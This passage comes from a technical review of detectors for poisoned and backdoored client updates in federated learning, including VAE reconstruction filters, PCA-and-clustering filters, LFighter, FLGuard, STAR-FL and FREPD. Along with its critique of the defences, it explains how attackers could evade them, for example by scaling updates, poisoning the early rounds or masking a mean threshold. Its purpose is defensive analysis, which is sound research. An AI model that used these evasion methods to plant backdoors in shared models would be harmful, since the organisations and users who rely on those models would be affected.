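Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) address both problems by building the reference without client updates. They assume the server has a public dataset for the same task. The server trains a copy of the model on that data, records the weights at each step, and trains a VAE on surrogate vectors sampled from the recorded weights. Clients cannot poison this reference, and it can cover late as well as early training because the server can train its copy for any number of steps.

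The VAE is much larger than the 2019 autoencoder, but the server trains it before the federated rounds begin, so the detector runs quickly during them. In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) timed it on five datasets. Preparation took between 400 and 4,528 seconds, and checking the clients afterwards took less than a tenth of a second.

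The server has no guarantee that the reference data resembles its clients' data. Public text may differ considerably from what people type on their phones. Even when the public data is a good match overall, a central training run learns from all the classes together. An honest client that trains on only two digits can therefore end up with weights unlike any recorded from that run.

The comparison makes most sense if the central run and the federated run also start from the same initial model. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with their connections, rearranges its parameters but leaves its output unchanged. Two runs that start from different random parameters can therefore reach equally good models whose weights do not correspond position by position.

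In their experiments, Li and colleagues trained the central model on the test portions of the datasets and gave the training portions to the clients. The reference updates were therefore clean and came from data about as close to the clients' data as a server could have. A real deployment would rarely have such good data, so the results are best read as what the method achieves under favorable conditions.

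### Theorem 1 and the small-harm argument

A detector of this kind accepts any update that looks ordinary enough. Li and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because a malicious change small enough to pass does little harm. Their Theorem 1 supports the argument for linear regression, showing that how far malicious clients can move the model from the one honest training would give depends on how many there are and how strongly they alter their updates. To do much damage, attackers need either many malicious clients or large changes, and large changes should raise their reconstruction error.

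A model with one parameter shows the reasoning. Let honest training move the parameter a fraction $r$ of the way towards its best value in every round. Malicious clients, with a share $f$ of the total weight, do the same but add a constant push $\varepsilon$. If $D_t$ is the gap between the attacked model and the honest one after $t$ rounds, then

$$D_{t+1}=(1-r)\,D_t+f\varepsilon$$

One round of attack shifts the model by $f\varepsilon$. If the attack continues, the gap grows until the honest correction balances the push, at

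$$D_\infty=\frac{f\varepsilon}{r}$$

With $r=0.1$, the lasting damage is ten times the damage of one round. Small pushes therefore add up, but in this model only to a fixed limit proportional to $\varepsilon$.

The case for extending this to neural networks is much weaker. Linear regression has a single best solution, and honest clients pull the model back towards it. A neural network has many solutions that do equally well on ordinary inputs, including some that contain a backdoor, and honest clients have no examples that would pull the model away from those.

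### A threshold at the mean error

The 2020 detector drops soft weighting and rejects every client whose reconstruction error exceeds the mean error of that round. The server does not have to choose a cutoff in advance or know how many attackers to expect. Li and colleagues also argue that a threshold that changes every round is harder for an attacker to evade.

The rule works best under a heavy, conspicuous attack and worst when there is no attack. Unless all the errors are equal, some lie above the mean, so the server rejects at least one client in every round. If four honest clients have errors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the mean is 2.5 and the server rejects the last two. If two attackers with errors of 20 join them, the mean rises to 8.33 and the server rejects only the two attackers.

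The shape of the error distribution determines how many honest clients the detector rejects in a round without attackers. If the error were the square of one Gaussian variable, about 32% of clients would have errors above the mean and be rejected. For a sum of many such squares, the share approaches 50%. Zhang and colleagues re-tested the detector with ten clients. With no attackers, it rejected between 30% and 60% of the clients in each of 30 settings, and about 40% on average.

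The MNIST results follow the pattern from the worked example almost exactly. With IID data, the detector made no mistakes in the twelve settings that included attackers. Its average false positive rate of 7% came entirely from the three settings without attackers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the pattern was less clear. With one attacker among ten IID clients, the detector caught the attacker but also rejected two or three honest clients each time. With four attackers, it rejected at most one honest client.

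With a mean threshold, one attacker's large error can also hide other attackers. Suppose that seven honest clients have errors of 1, two attackers have errors of 5, and a third attacker has an error of 1,000. The mean is 101.7, so the server rejects only the third attacker and accepts the other two. This is another case of masking, but it affects the threshold instead of the fit. The median, which the 2019 paper gives as an alternative, would resist this masking, but it rejects half the clients in every round when all errors differ. In the FEMNIST test, which had 6 attackers among 20 clients, it would have rejected at least 4 honest clients per round.

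Li and colleagues nevertheless report that their detector causes negligible loss of accuracy when every client is honest. The two findings are compatible because one concerns rejected clients and the other concerns the final model's accuracy. If 100 clients have similar data and the server averages only 60 of their updates, the random error of the average grows by a factor of about 1.3, which usually has little effect on the final model. The loss should be greater when the same unusual clients are rejected round after round because their reconstruction errors are above the mean.

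The re-test by Zhang and colleagues shows only a weak sign of this, and its runs included attackers. It used three backdoor patterns on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. With non-IID data, accuracy with the VAE detector was 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points below that of ordinary averaging in all three tests. With IID data, it was at most 0.2 points below in two tests and 2.1 points below in the third. False alarms may not fully explain these losses, because Zhang and colleagues' own detector lost 2.3 and 5.0 points in two of the non-IID tests, though it raised far fewer false alarms elsewhere. Removing attackers also removes any useful data they hold. Zhang and colleagues' detector uses the mean only to identify suspects, and it does not remove them unless they are far enough from the other clients.

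### What the 2020 tests covered

Li and colleagues tested the VAE on MNIST, FEMNIST and Sentiment140, a sentiment analysis dataset of tweets. Of the 100 clients in each round, they made 30 or 50 malicious for untargeted attacks (sign flipping and additive noise) and 20 or 30 malicious for backdoor attacks. F1 ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 across the combinations of dataset and attack.

Even the lowest of these scores is good, but different kinds of error can produce it. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, an F1 of 0.87 could mean that the detector caught every attacker but wrongly rejected 9 honest clients, or that it rejected no honest clients but missed 7 attackers. The second outcome is far more dangerous if the attackers are planting a backdoor.

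The proportion of attackers in the experiments also helps the threshold perform well. With 20 to 50 conspicuous attackers in each round, the mean error is well above the honest errors, as in the example with two attackers at 20. No experiment has only one or two attackers among the 100 clients, which is where the threshold would be expected to reject the most honest clients per attacker found.

The attackers also used model replacement in the image backdoor, which turned the digit 7 into a 5. A sample of a scaled-up update is scaled up too, so it will usually be hard to reconstruct regardless of the attacker's training data. The F1 scores may therefore reflect the scaling more than the wrong labels. A simple limit on the length of updates might have caught mostly the same clients.

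Neither paper tested ordinary label flipping without scaling, which a random sample of the parameters is less likely to catch.

### Later tests of the same detector

Like the original experiments, the re-test by Zhang and colleagues gave the VAE an advantage by building its reference from each dataset's test data. They used backdoors that respond to a small pattern in an image or an added word in a text. The detector did well on simple images, keeping the backdoor's success rate at or below 0.3% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in a test of continuous attacks with 40% of clients malicious.

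On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, the defense remained effective while no more than 20% of clients were malicious. The backdoor succeeded 54.6% of the time when 30% were malicious and 56.4% when 40% were. Zhang and colleagues suspect that sampled updates represent complex models poorly and that varied client data makes this worse.

The detector did worst on AG-News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. With IID data, it rejected 63% of the honest clients but only 25% of the attackers. One possible cause is that most of a text model's parameters describe individual words. The attack relied on a single added word, so most of a random sample of parameters would be unrelated to it. But on Yahoo Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic, the backdoor's success rate stayed at or below 7.1% in a run with 20 clients.

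These are small experiments by researchers with a competing detector, and with ten clients a single mistake changes the false positive rate by ten percentage points or more. But an earlier test in *FLDetector* (2022), which also proposes a rival method, had a similar result. It gave the VAE a reference built from all the clients' training data combined, which no real server would have. On FEMNIST, under an untargeted attack with ordinary averaging, the VAE still missed 99% of the malicious clients. The reference was clean and matched the clients' data exactly, so better public data would not have solved the problem. *FLDetector* attributes such failures to malicious updates that look too much like honest ones.

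## 2020 to 2026: from PCA plots of label-flipping clients to automatic filters

Tolpegin and colleagues designed their 2020 detector for plain label flipping, which the two autoencoder papers did not test. The detector does not need a clean reference.

### The damage from flipped labels

The experiments divided the training images at random among 50 clients, so the data was IID. In each of 200 rounds, five clients trained for one pass over their images. On CIFAR-10, the malicious clients relabelled their dog pictures as cats. The table gives the average drop in dog recall over ten runs, where recall is the share of dog test images that the finished model recognises.

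| Malicious clients | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of dog recall (percentage points) | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

The model recognised about 69% of the dogs without an attack and none when 40% of clients were malicious. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, because dogs make up a tenth of the test images and recall on other classes rose. A server that checks only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

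It is also hard to guess which class an attacker will choose, because the classes a model already confuses are not always the easiest targets. With 10% of clients malicious, flipping airplanes to birds reduced recall by 10.2 points, more than flipping dogs to cats did, even though the unpoisoned model mistook 200 of the 1,000 dog test images for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds.

The damage fades quickly once the attack stops. When malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, the final model was about as good as an unpoisoned one. When they joined only after round 75, the result depended on the last round. Dog recall was 57.5% if that round included at least one malicious client and 73.1% if it included none. A detector that takes many rounds to identify the attackers can still protect the final model if the server excludes them before training ends.

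### Why the output layer gives the flip away

By the formula given earlier, one gradient step changes the weights of the output node for class $c$ by $\eta(y_c-p_c)h$. Suppose a client trains on the same dog picture twice from the same model, once with the right label and once with the label "cat". The differences between the two steps are

$$\text{dog node: }\;-\eta p_{\text{dog}}h-\eta(1-p_{\text{dog}})h=-\eta h$$

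$$\text{cat node: }\;\eta(1-p_{\text{cat}})h+\eta p_{\text{cat}}h=+\eta h$$

The other eight nodes change by the same amount whether or not the label is flipped. The probabilities cancel in the difference between the flipped and honest updates, so a flipped label shifts the nodes for the true and false labels as much late in training as early on, as long as $h$ keeps its size. Honest changes shrink as training continues. When the model gives a dog picture a probability of 0.5 for dog, the honest step on the dog node is $0.5\,\eta h$, and at 0.95 it is $0.05\,\eta h$.

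The shift summed over all of a client's dog pictures points in a single direction, that of their average $h$, so one principal component can capture it. The cancellation is exact only for the first step, because the two training runs start every later step from different weights.

Tolpegin and colleagues relied on the observation that malicious updates differ from honest ones in these parameters. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022), Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues derived the gradients and measured the effect. They had one client train ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, first with correct labels and then with its cat images labelled as dogs.

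| Part of the update | Length, honest | Length, flipped | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.4° |
| Output layer | 73 | 100 | 69° |
| Source and target nodes | 23 | 64 | 115° |
| Other output nodes | 55 | 66 | 18° |

The two vectors have almost the same length and direction over the whole update, but point in largely opposite directions in the parameters of the two affected nodes. Those nodes hold only 1,026 parameters in a standard ResNet18 with ten classes, so a random surrogate vector is even less likely to reveal the attack in that model than in the small digit classifier.

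### Pooling the updates and plotting them

Tolpegin and colleagues start with a suspected source class. For each client in each round, the server subtracts the global model from the client's weights and keeps only the parameters feeding that class's output node. In their CIFAR-10 network, this leaves 129 numbers (128 weights and a bias). The server collects these vectors over many rounds, standardises them, reduces them to two dimensions with PCA and plots them.

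Pooling updates across rounds gives PCA enough data. A single round has only five updates, which span at most four directions after centring, and many rounds contain no attacker. The published plots pool 950 updates from the 190 rounds after the tenth. When 2% of clients are malicious, there is one attacker, which the server would select about 19 times in those rounds.

Pooling updates across rounds is risky because honest updates change as the model converges, which the paper calls gradient drift. An honest update from round 11 might be as far from one in round 190 as an attacker's is. In the plots, the attackers' updates still stayed separate from the honest ones, perhaps because the shift caused by a flipped label is nearly constant. The printed algorithm might also help, because it subtracts the global model produced by the round instead of the one the round started with. If the code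 does the same, it removes whatever the five clients have in common. With one attacker among the five, the attacker's update would then lie on one side of zero, at 80% of its original distance from the honest average, and the honest updates would average 20% of that distance on the other side.

Malicious and honest updates separated clearly on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and the separation is most striking with 2% of clients malicious. In the simplified setting of the worked example, the direction separating such a small group from the honest clients becomes one of the two plotted components only if the group's displacement is about seven times the honest standard deviation along the component being replaced. The clear separation therefore suggests a very large gap in these few parameters. The method can also expose an attacker before the attack does noticeable harm, since one malicious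 client among 50 did not lower dog recall.

This method produces a plot, and someone has to look at it and decide whether there are two groups and which one to block. The published plots colour each point by whether the client was really malicious, information a server does not have, and the paper gives no threshold, detection rate or false positive rate. If the source class is unknown, someone has to inspect ten plots for CIFAR-10 and a hundred for CIFAR-100, and every additional plot is another opportunity to mistake a chance pattern among honest clients for an attack.

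The IID data also avoids a problem that most deployments would have, which is that honest clients can resemble attackers. An honest client with no dog pictures pushes the dog node down on every image it trains on, because the correct answer is never "dog". An attacker pushes the node in a similar direction, though usually harder. Tolpegin and colleagues left non-IID data for future work, along with attackers who flip only some of their source images. Flipping half of them would roughly halve the displacement $\delta$. The principal component aligns with the attackers' displacement only when $f\delta^2$ is large enough, so detection would then require about four times as many attackers.

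### Removing the largest projections

Divide-and-Conquer, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr presented at the NDSS security conference in 2021, replaces the human observer with a fixed rule. The server picks a random set of parameters and keeps only those entries of each update. It subtracts the mean and finds the top singular vector of the centred updates, which is their first principal component. Each client's outlier score is the square of its update's projection onto that component. The server marks the clients with the highest scores for removal, then repeats the procedure with a new random set of parameters. It averages only the updates from clients it never marked.

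The rule therefore works when the attackers' updates are displaced far enough to align the principal component with that displacement. Random sampling reduces computation but has the same weakness against label flipping as the surrogate vectors.

The server also has to decide how many clients to remove. In *FLGuard*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) describe this number as a multiple of the number of malicious clients, which the server would have to know or guess. If the server assumes 12 of 60 clients are malicious and the multiple is one, it removes at least 12 clients in every round, even when all 60 are honest. It removes more if it flags different clients in different samples.

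Lee and colleagues compared Divide-and-Conquer with their own method under attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, with 20% of clients malicious. In six of the tests, the attackers knew the honest clients' updates and the server's aggregation rule. On IID MNIST data, Divide-and-Conquer kept the model's accuracy at 93% or higher in all six. On FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting, accuracy was 84% without an attack. It stayed above 80% in three of the six tests but fell to 7% or less in the other three.

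A likely explanation is that the writers differ so much that the top singular vector reflects their differences instead of the attack. Honest clients with unusual handwriting would then get the highest scores, and the server would remove them and keep the attackers. Lee and colleagues report only the finished model's accuracy, however, so we cannot confirm from their results which clients the filter removed.

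### Finding the attacked classes

Jebreel and colleagues criticised the 2020 method because it must either know the source class or try every class. Their defence, LFighter, identifies both the source and target classes from the updates. For each output node, it adds up the lengths of all clients' gradients for that node's parameters. It presumes that the two nodes with the largest totals are the source and target. The reasoning is that honest and malicious clients keep pulling these nodes in opposite directions, so the errors there stay large while the errors at the other nodes shrink as the model improves.

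LFighter uses PCA only to illustrate the separation. Its filter splits the clients into two groups by running k-means on the full gradients of the two nodes. K-means places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

Using both nodes helps with non-IID data. An honest client with no dog images may push the dog node down, but its training should push the cat node up only if it has cat images. In tests on moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, where 6 of 20 clients were malicious, PCA plots of the whole update or the whole output layer did not separate malicious from honest clients. Plots of only the two nodes' gradients separated them more clearly.

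The choice of classes makes some of these tests easier than they look. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, the unpoisoned model confused dogs and cats more than any other pair, so their output nodes could have the largest gradients without any attack. The text experiment classified film reviews as positive or negative, so there was only one possible pair to find. The MNIST experiments, where attackers relabelled 7 as 1, are a better test of whether LFighter can find the attacked pair.

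LFighter decides which group is malicious by combining each group's size with how closely its members agree. For each client, it finds the largest angle between that client's gradient and any other in the group. It averages these angles and multiplies the average by the group's share of all clients, then rejects the group with the lower score. If 70 honest clients have an average largest angle of 90° and 30 attackers have one of 40°, the scores are 63 and 12, and the server drops the attackers. With equal numbers of honest clients and attackers, the scores are 45 and 20, so the server still drops the attackers.

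Jebreel and colleagues state that on IID CIFAR-10 data LFighter excluded every attacker and kept every honest client, even when half the clients were malicious, but they give no table of detection rates. Their stability figures raise some doubt about the 50% case. The coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of source-class accuracy during training rose from 0.14 with 40% malicious clients to 0.24 with 50%. Training on fewer honest clients could explain part of the increase, but so could rounds in which the filter dropped the wrong group.

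With extremely non-IID data, where every client holds a single digit, two groups are not enough, so LFighter uses a clustering method that finds the number of groups. Each digit tends to form its own group. Attackers who relabel 7 as 1 land close to the honest clients who have 1s, because both push the node for 1 upwards. When two groups share the same strongest node, LFighter rejects the smaller one, along with any client that belongs to no group. In a test with ten honest clients holding 1s and up to ten clients holding 7s, some of them malicious, the paper reports no false positives. The rule requires fewer attackers than honest clients with the target class, but allows attackers to outnumber the honest clients with the source class.

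The server must know which kind of data its clients hold before it can choose between the two versions. Jebreel and colleagues suggest looking at a projection, asking the clients, or checking the signs of the output biases. Malicious clients could lie if asked, and looking at a projection requires some of the human judgement that the filter was supposed to replace.

### PCA followed by clustering

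Other filters project the updates with PCA and then cluster them. A 2021 method against label flipping combines k-means with kernel PCA, which runs PCA on a table of pairwise similarities between updates and can separate groups that no straight direction separates. *RFLBAT* (2022) uses ordinary PCA and k-means against backdoors, and selects which updates to keep by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it does not by itself rule out an update that has been multiplied by 100.

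FLGuard (Lee et al., 2024) adds a neural network before PCA. It makes two versions of every update, one with the 3,072 entries that vary most between clients and one with 3,072 randomly sampled entries. It then trains an encoder for each version to place two slightly noisy copies of the same update close together and away from copies of other updates. The encoders train without labels on all the updates from the last few rounds, including any poisoned ones.

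FLGuard projects the encoded updates onto two principal components, forms two clusters and treats the larger one as honest. It does this separately for each of its two encoders and averages only the updates from clients that fall in the larger cluster both times. Requiring both results to agree should let fewer attackers through but also reject more honest clients. Training the encoders took 22 seconds on FEMNIST, and the server needs to repeat it only every five rounds. Filtering one round took 78 milliseconds.

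Across the FEMNIST tests, FLGuard's accuracy averaged 83.6% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. It avoided the collapses that affected Divide-and-Conquer. But it was weaker against one of the two label-flipping attacks on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy was 68.1% and Divide-and-Conquer's was 71.2%. FLGuard selects the entries that vary most or picks entries at random, and neither method specifically targets the output nodes of the flipped classes. The paper does not report how many attackers or honest clients the filter rejected.

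*BART-FL* (Jueal Mia and Hadi Amini, 2025) uses the same combination of PCA and clustering against backdoors in cross-silo federated learning, where the clients are a small number of organisations instead of many phones. It isolates and suppresses malicious updates while keeping accuracy on clean data.

*SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) brought back a clean reference, in the form of a validation dataset on which the server tests each client's update. The server also projects the updates onto five components and clusters them with k-means. Each update's trust score combines how anomalous it looks, how badly the resulting model does on the validation data and how large the update is. The size term raises trust as the update grows, on the assumption that malicious clients tend to send small gradients. It therefore rewards an attacker who scales up a backdoored update, when it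 should penalize them.

SecureFed's only test used 20 clients, three rounds and IID MNIST data with one flipped class. With 30% of clients malicious, SecureFed's accuracy was 93.1%, against 92.7% for plain averaging. With 48% malicious, SecureFed reached 92.5% and plain averaging 84.4%. Kavuri and colleagues also report precision and recall, but for the digit classifier's predictions. These figures do not show whether PCA found the malicious clients or whether SecureFed's accuracy was mostly due to the validation data.

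### Rejecting the more uniform group

*STAR-FL* reduces the clients' last-layer updates to two components and splits the clients into two groups with k-means. It then averages the cosine similarity over all pairs within each group and rejects the group with the higher average. This rule relies on the uniformity of poisoned last-layer updates described earlier, rather than on the assumption that the smaller group is malicious.

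The two rules may differ less than they seem to, because the similarity rule mostly picks out the smaller group when both are equally spread out. PCA normally centres the updates first, so the angles are measured from the overall mean, which lies closer to the larger group. Suppose each group is a disc of radius 1, their centres are 5 apart, and 20% of the clients are malicious. The mean then lies 4 from the malicious centre and 1 from the honest one. From there, the malicious group fits within 15° on either side of its centre, while the honest group covers a half-circle of directions. The malicious updates therefore look far more uniform in direction, even though both groups are equally spread out.

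The rule is also undefined for a group with one member, since there are no pairs to average. This could happen often in the STAR-FL experiments with 10% of clients malicious. Two of the 20 clients were malicious and each round used 10 clients, so about 53% of rounds would include exactly one malicious client. An additional step removes updates that lie far from the centre of their group, but it can't remove the update of a client alone in its group, because that update is the centre.

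STAR-FL has two other defences that might catch such a client. The first compares each client's update with a running average of its earlier updates, which works against attackers who poison only some rounds. In the paper's description, the server removes clients that both checks flag, but in its algorithm the server keeps only clients that pass both, so either check can remove a client. The algorithm's rule is much stricter, because k-means always produces a group for the server to reject. The second defence counts, for each parameter, how many of the remaining clients' updates would raise it and how many would lower it. If they do not agree clearly enough, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to their average.

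With 30% of clients malicious and IID data, STAR-FL reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 3.6% on Fashion-MNIST and from 77.5% to 4.1% on CIFAR-10. These figures describe all three defences together. The paper tested them separately only with 10% malicious:

| Defence | Backdoor success, Fashion-MNIST | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 | Recall on clean dogs, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA and clustering alone | 2.0% | 4.6% | 69.2% |
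| Agreement on signs alone | 1.3% | 4.7% | 57.4% |
| All three | 2.3% | 3.2% | 57.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the PCA filter alone stopped the backdoor about as well as the full system, which did 1.4 points better but had 11.5 points lower dog recall. The full system may be more useful when 30% of clients are malicious, but the paper has no separate tests at that level. Like the FLGuard paper, it reports no detection or false positive rates.

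The filter was less reliable on non-IID data, even though STAR-FL chose the number of groups from the data in these tests. With 30% malicious clients and the more uneven of two data splits, the backdoor succeeded 20.1% of the time on Fashion-MNIST and 13.0% on CIFAR-10, and overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 43%. The paper's explanation is that attackers with different local data also send more varied updates, which removes the uniformity the rule relies on.

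### When each rule rejects the wrong clients

Rejecting the more uniform group fails when honest clients' updates are more alike than the attackers' updates. Jebreel and colleagues saw this with FoolsGold, an earlier defence that reduces the weight of clients with similar updates. On IID MNIST data, honest clients' updates were so alike that FoolsGold penalised them, and the attack succeeded almost every time. Plain averaging, which includes no defence, did well in the same test. FoolsGold also did poorly when each client had images of only one digit, because honest clients with the same digit sent nearly the same update. It generally worked on IID CIFAR-10 data, whose images are more varied.

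LFighter's combined score protects against this in some cases but not all. If 70 honest clients have an average largest angle of 20°, their score is 14. Thirty attackers would then escape rejection if their average were above 47°.

Rejecting the smaller group excludes honest clients when those with rare data form their own cluster. A method that always makes two groups and rejects one also excludes honest clients in rounds without attackers, as the mean-error threshold does. k-means excludes especially many, since it tends to split a single spherical cloud of points roughly in half. FLGuard joins clusters by their closest members, which more often leaves one large group and a few outliers. This may help explain why it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when there was no attack.

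All these filters need a visible gap between honest and poisoned updates. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hammer and Anvil* that a backdoor update close enough to the honest ones will pass any outlier filter that still allows the model to learn.

Even with a clear gap between the two groups, the honest group can be the smaller one by chance. The server usually samples only some clients each round, and attackers who are a minority overall can be a majority of the sample. In Tolpegin and colleagues' setup, with five clients drawn from 50, this happens in about 5% of rounds if 20% of clients are malicious and 31% if 40% are. A filter that keeps the larger group would then keep the attackers. FLGuard's experiments avoid the problem by fixing the malicious share at 20% in every round. Pooling updates over many rounds, as the 2020 method does, also makes a malicious majority in any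 one round much less likely to matter.

Attackers can hold a majority in more rounds by being available when honest clients are not. Phone keyboards, for example, may train only while the phone is charging and on Wi-Fi, so many honest phones are unavailable during the day. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated this by giving malicious clients a higher chance of selection. If each of the five places in a round goes to an attacker with probability 0.6, attackers hold a majority in 68% of rounds, even if they make up only 10% of all clients.

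## 2021 to 2026: training the detector without clean data

The 2020 detector needs a public dataset for the clients' task, which many servers don't have. In *FedCAM* (2024), Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues call the detector's need for known normal examples a strong assumption in real applications. Several methods published since 2021 avoid this need by learning from the clients' own updates or by skipping training, but each relies on an assumption to make up for the missing clean data.

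### Five honest rounds

In FREPD, Gu and colleagues assume that attackers need time to take over devices, so the server treats every update from the first five rounds as honest. It trains a VAE on surrogate vectors sampled from those updates. In the tests on MNIST and FEMNIST, 50 devices took part in each round, which gave 250 training updates. On Vehicle, a set of recordings of passing vehicles from 23 sensors, ten devices per round gave only 50 updates.

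The server also models the reconstruction errors of these early updates. It fits eight families of probability distribution to them, including the normal, gamma and log-normal, and chooses one with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares $F_n(e)$, the share of observed errors at or below $e$, with $F(e)$, the share that the fitted distribution predicts, and takes the largest gap:

$$D=\max_e\,\lvert F_n(e)-F(e)\rvert$$

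A small $D$ means a close fit overall, but the test gives no extra weight to high errors, which matter most for the cutoff. There are also few high errors to fit. The top tenth contains only 25 errors out of 250, or 5 out of 50.

From the sixth round on, an update must pass two filters. The mean filter uses Li and colleagues' mean-error threshold. The probability filter then rejects clients whose errors are unlikely under the fitted distribution. Gu and colleagues describe it as keeping updates "with higher probability than 90% of updates". They probably mean a cutoff that about 90% of honest updates would pass. Taken literally, the phrase would keep at most 5 of 50 clients. Each client in their MNIST data has two digits, so five clients would cover about seven of the ten digits on average, which fits poorly with the method's strong results on MNIST.

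The probability filter helps against masking. In the earlier example, one attacker's error of 1,000 raised the mean so far that two attackers with errors of 5 passed. If honest errors stayed close to 1 during the first five rounds, the probability filter would catch both using the fitted distribution. With the same VAE, FREPD should therefore miss fewer attackers than the mean filter alone. It will reject at least as many honest clients, because the probability filter cannot restore any that the mean filter has rejected.

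The fitted distribution can also become outdated, because honest updates shrink as the model converges. For a linear autoencoder with no offset, the error is proportional to the square of the update's length. If honest updates shrink to a tenth of their early length, their errors fall to a hundredth, but the cutoff stays the same. The probability filter would accept an attacker's update ten times as long as the honest ones. The mean filter compares clients within a round, so it would still catch this update unless another attacker had raised the mean.

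### How FREPD performed

Gu and colleagues made 10% or 30% of the selected devices malicious. On Vehicle and MNIST, FREPD produced the most accurate model under all three untargeted attacks. On FEMNIST, it came first under sign flipping but second to the geometric median under the other two attacks. FREPD used the geometric median to combine the updates that passed its filters, so under those two attacks the filters made the model less accurate. The filters may have rejected honest clients with unusual data, since each client had only five of the ten letters in the dataset.

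FREPD also did best in a backdoor test on MNIST with 30% of the selected devices malicious. The backdoor succeeded often against both the geometric median and the 2020 detector, which averages the updates it accepts. Compared with the 2020 detector, FREPD has an extra filter and combines updates differently, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two changes. Gu and colleagues report no detection or false positive rates.

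The malicious updates were also very large. In the same-value attack, a malicious client sends an update with every entry set to 100. If 10% of equally weighted clients do this, averaging moves every parameter by about 10 in one round, while the weights of a trained network are mostly well below 1. The additive noise and fourfold sign flipping were also extreme, and the backdoor attackers used model replacement. A simple limit on the length of each update might have stopped most of these attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how well FREPD would detect subtler ones.

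### An attacker in the first five rounds

The tests follow the paper's assumption that nobody attacks in the first five rounds. This is plausible if the attacker has to break into other people's phones, but less so if the attacker registers its own devices before training begins. If 30% of the devices were malicious from the start, about 75 of the 250 updates in the VAE's MNIST training data would be poisoned. Attackers who sent nearly identical updates could train the VAE to reconstruct them, as in the worked example, and their later updates could then pass both filters.

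Early attackers can weaken the probability filter even if the VAE never learns to reconstruct their updates. Suppose errors from honest updates have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A normal distribution fitted to these errors would put the 90% cutoff at 12.6. If a fifth of the early updates are poisoned and have errors of 20, the fitted mean rises to 12, the standard deviation to 4.4 and the cutoff to 17.6. Attackers could later send milder updates with errors of 17, which would pass. The mean filter would normally catch these updates, but a single attacker with a huge error could raise the mean and let the others through.

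Tolpegin and colleagues found that the global model recovers when label flipping stops early. But FREPD's server trains its VAE only once, so poison from the first five rounds would affect every later decision.

### A network that nobody trains

*Detecting Malicious Model Updates from Federated Learning on Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (Gu and Yang, 2021) introduced FedCVAE, which needs no training, according to Bellafqira and colleagues. By their account, the server subtracts the geometric median $m$ of all the clients' surrogate vectors from each client's vector $x_i$. It feeds the difference, $u_i=x_i-m$, into a CVAE with the training round number as its label. Because the network is untrained, the reconstruction error is near zero for inputs near zero and large for inputs far from zero.

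This works only if the untrained network outputs values close to zero, which small random starting weights would normally ensure. If the last layer forced outputs into the range from 0 to 1, every entry would start near 0.5, and even a client exactly at the median would have a large error.

Suppose that the output $r_i$ is never longer than $\rho$. For any client at least $\rho$ away from the median, the triangle inequality gives

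$$(\lVert u_i\rVert-\rho)^2\;\le\;\lVert u_i-r_i\rVert^2\;\le\;(\lVert u_i\rVert+\rho)^2$$

With $\rho=0.5$, a client at distance 2 has an error between 2.25 and 6.25, and a client at distance 10 has an error between 90.25 and 110.25. The network can reverse the order of two clients only if their distances differ by less than $2\rho$. FedCVAE would therefore rank clients almost exactly by their distance from the geometric median, which the server could do without a neural network. The round number would add nothing useful, because an untrained network has not learned how honest updates change over time.

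This conclusion is an inference from Bellafqira and colleagues' description. Neither they nor Gu and Yang report it. It would not hold if the server trained the CVAE at any stage.

A distance filter avoids the contamination problem because it has no trained network for attackers to poison. It relies on the geometric median, which stays near the honest updates as long as attackers are a clear minority. In the worked example with two attackers at $(0,4,0)$ among six clients, the geometric median is about $(0,\,0.80,\,0)$. The squared distances are 10.2 for the attackers, 4.6 for the honest clients at $-2$ and $2$, and 1.6 for the other two. A cutoff at the mean, 5.5, rejects only the attackers, whereas filtering by PCA reconstruction error accepted both.

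A distance filter also cannot learn which differences between honest clients are normal. In the five-client example, PCA gave the attacker, at $(0,2,0)$, an error of 2.56, against 0.16 for each honest client. The attacker's squared distance from the geometric median is only 2.7, compared with 4.1 for the honest clients at $-2$ and $2$ on the first axis. PCA ignores that axis because honest updates vary along it, but the distance filter counts variation along every axis equally. The filter is therefore likely to reject honest clients with unusual data, and it will accept a backdoored update that stays close to the median.

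Bellafqira and colleagues similarly argue that surrogate vectors make backdoors and other small changes to the parameters hard to detect. They report that their own detector, which uses the outputs of a hidden layer instead of the parameters, did better than FedCVAE against backdoors in tests on IID MNIST data.

### Using one VAE to choose another's training data

Huang's master's thesis at York University in Toronto, *Anomaly Detection and Attack Mitigation in Federated Learning* (2025), describes DVTG (Dual-VAE with Truncated Gaussian), a method that uses one VAE to select training data for another.

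In the early rounds, the server trains a selection VAE on all the clients' updates, including any poisoned ones. It presumes that the half with the lowest reconstruction errors is clean and trains a detection VAE on that half. In later rounds, it rejects every client whose error exceeds

$$\tau=\mu_{\text{clean}}+2\sigma_{\text{clean}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors in the presumed clean half. Unlike the mean filter, this threshold does not depend on the errors in the current round, so the server can accept every client when nobody attacks. Huang chose two standard deviations over the more common three because honest errors vary widely in federated learning, and a looser threshold would let more attackers through.

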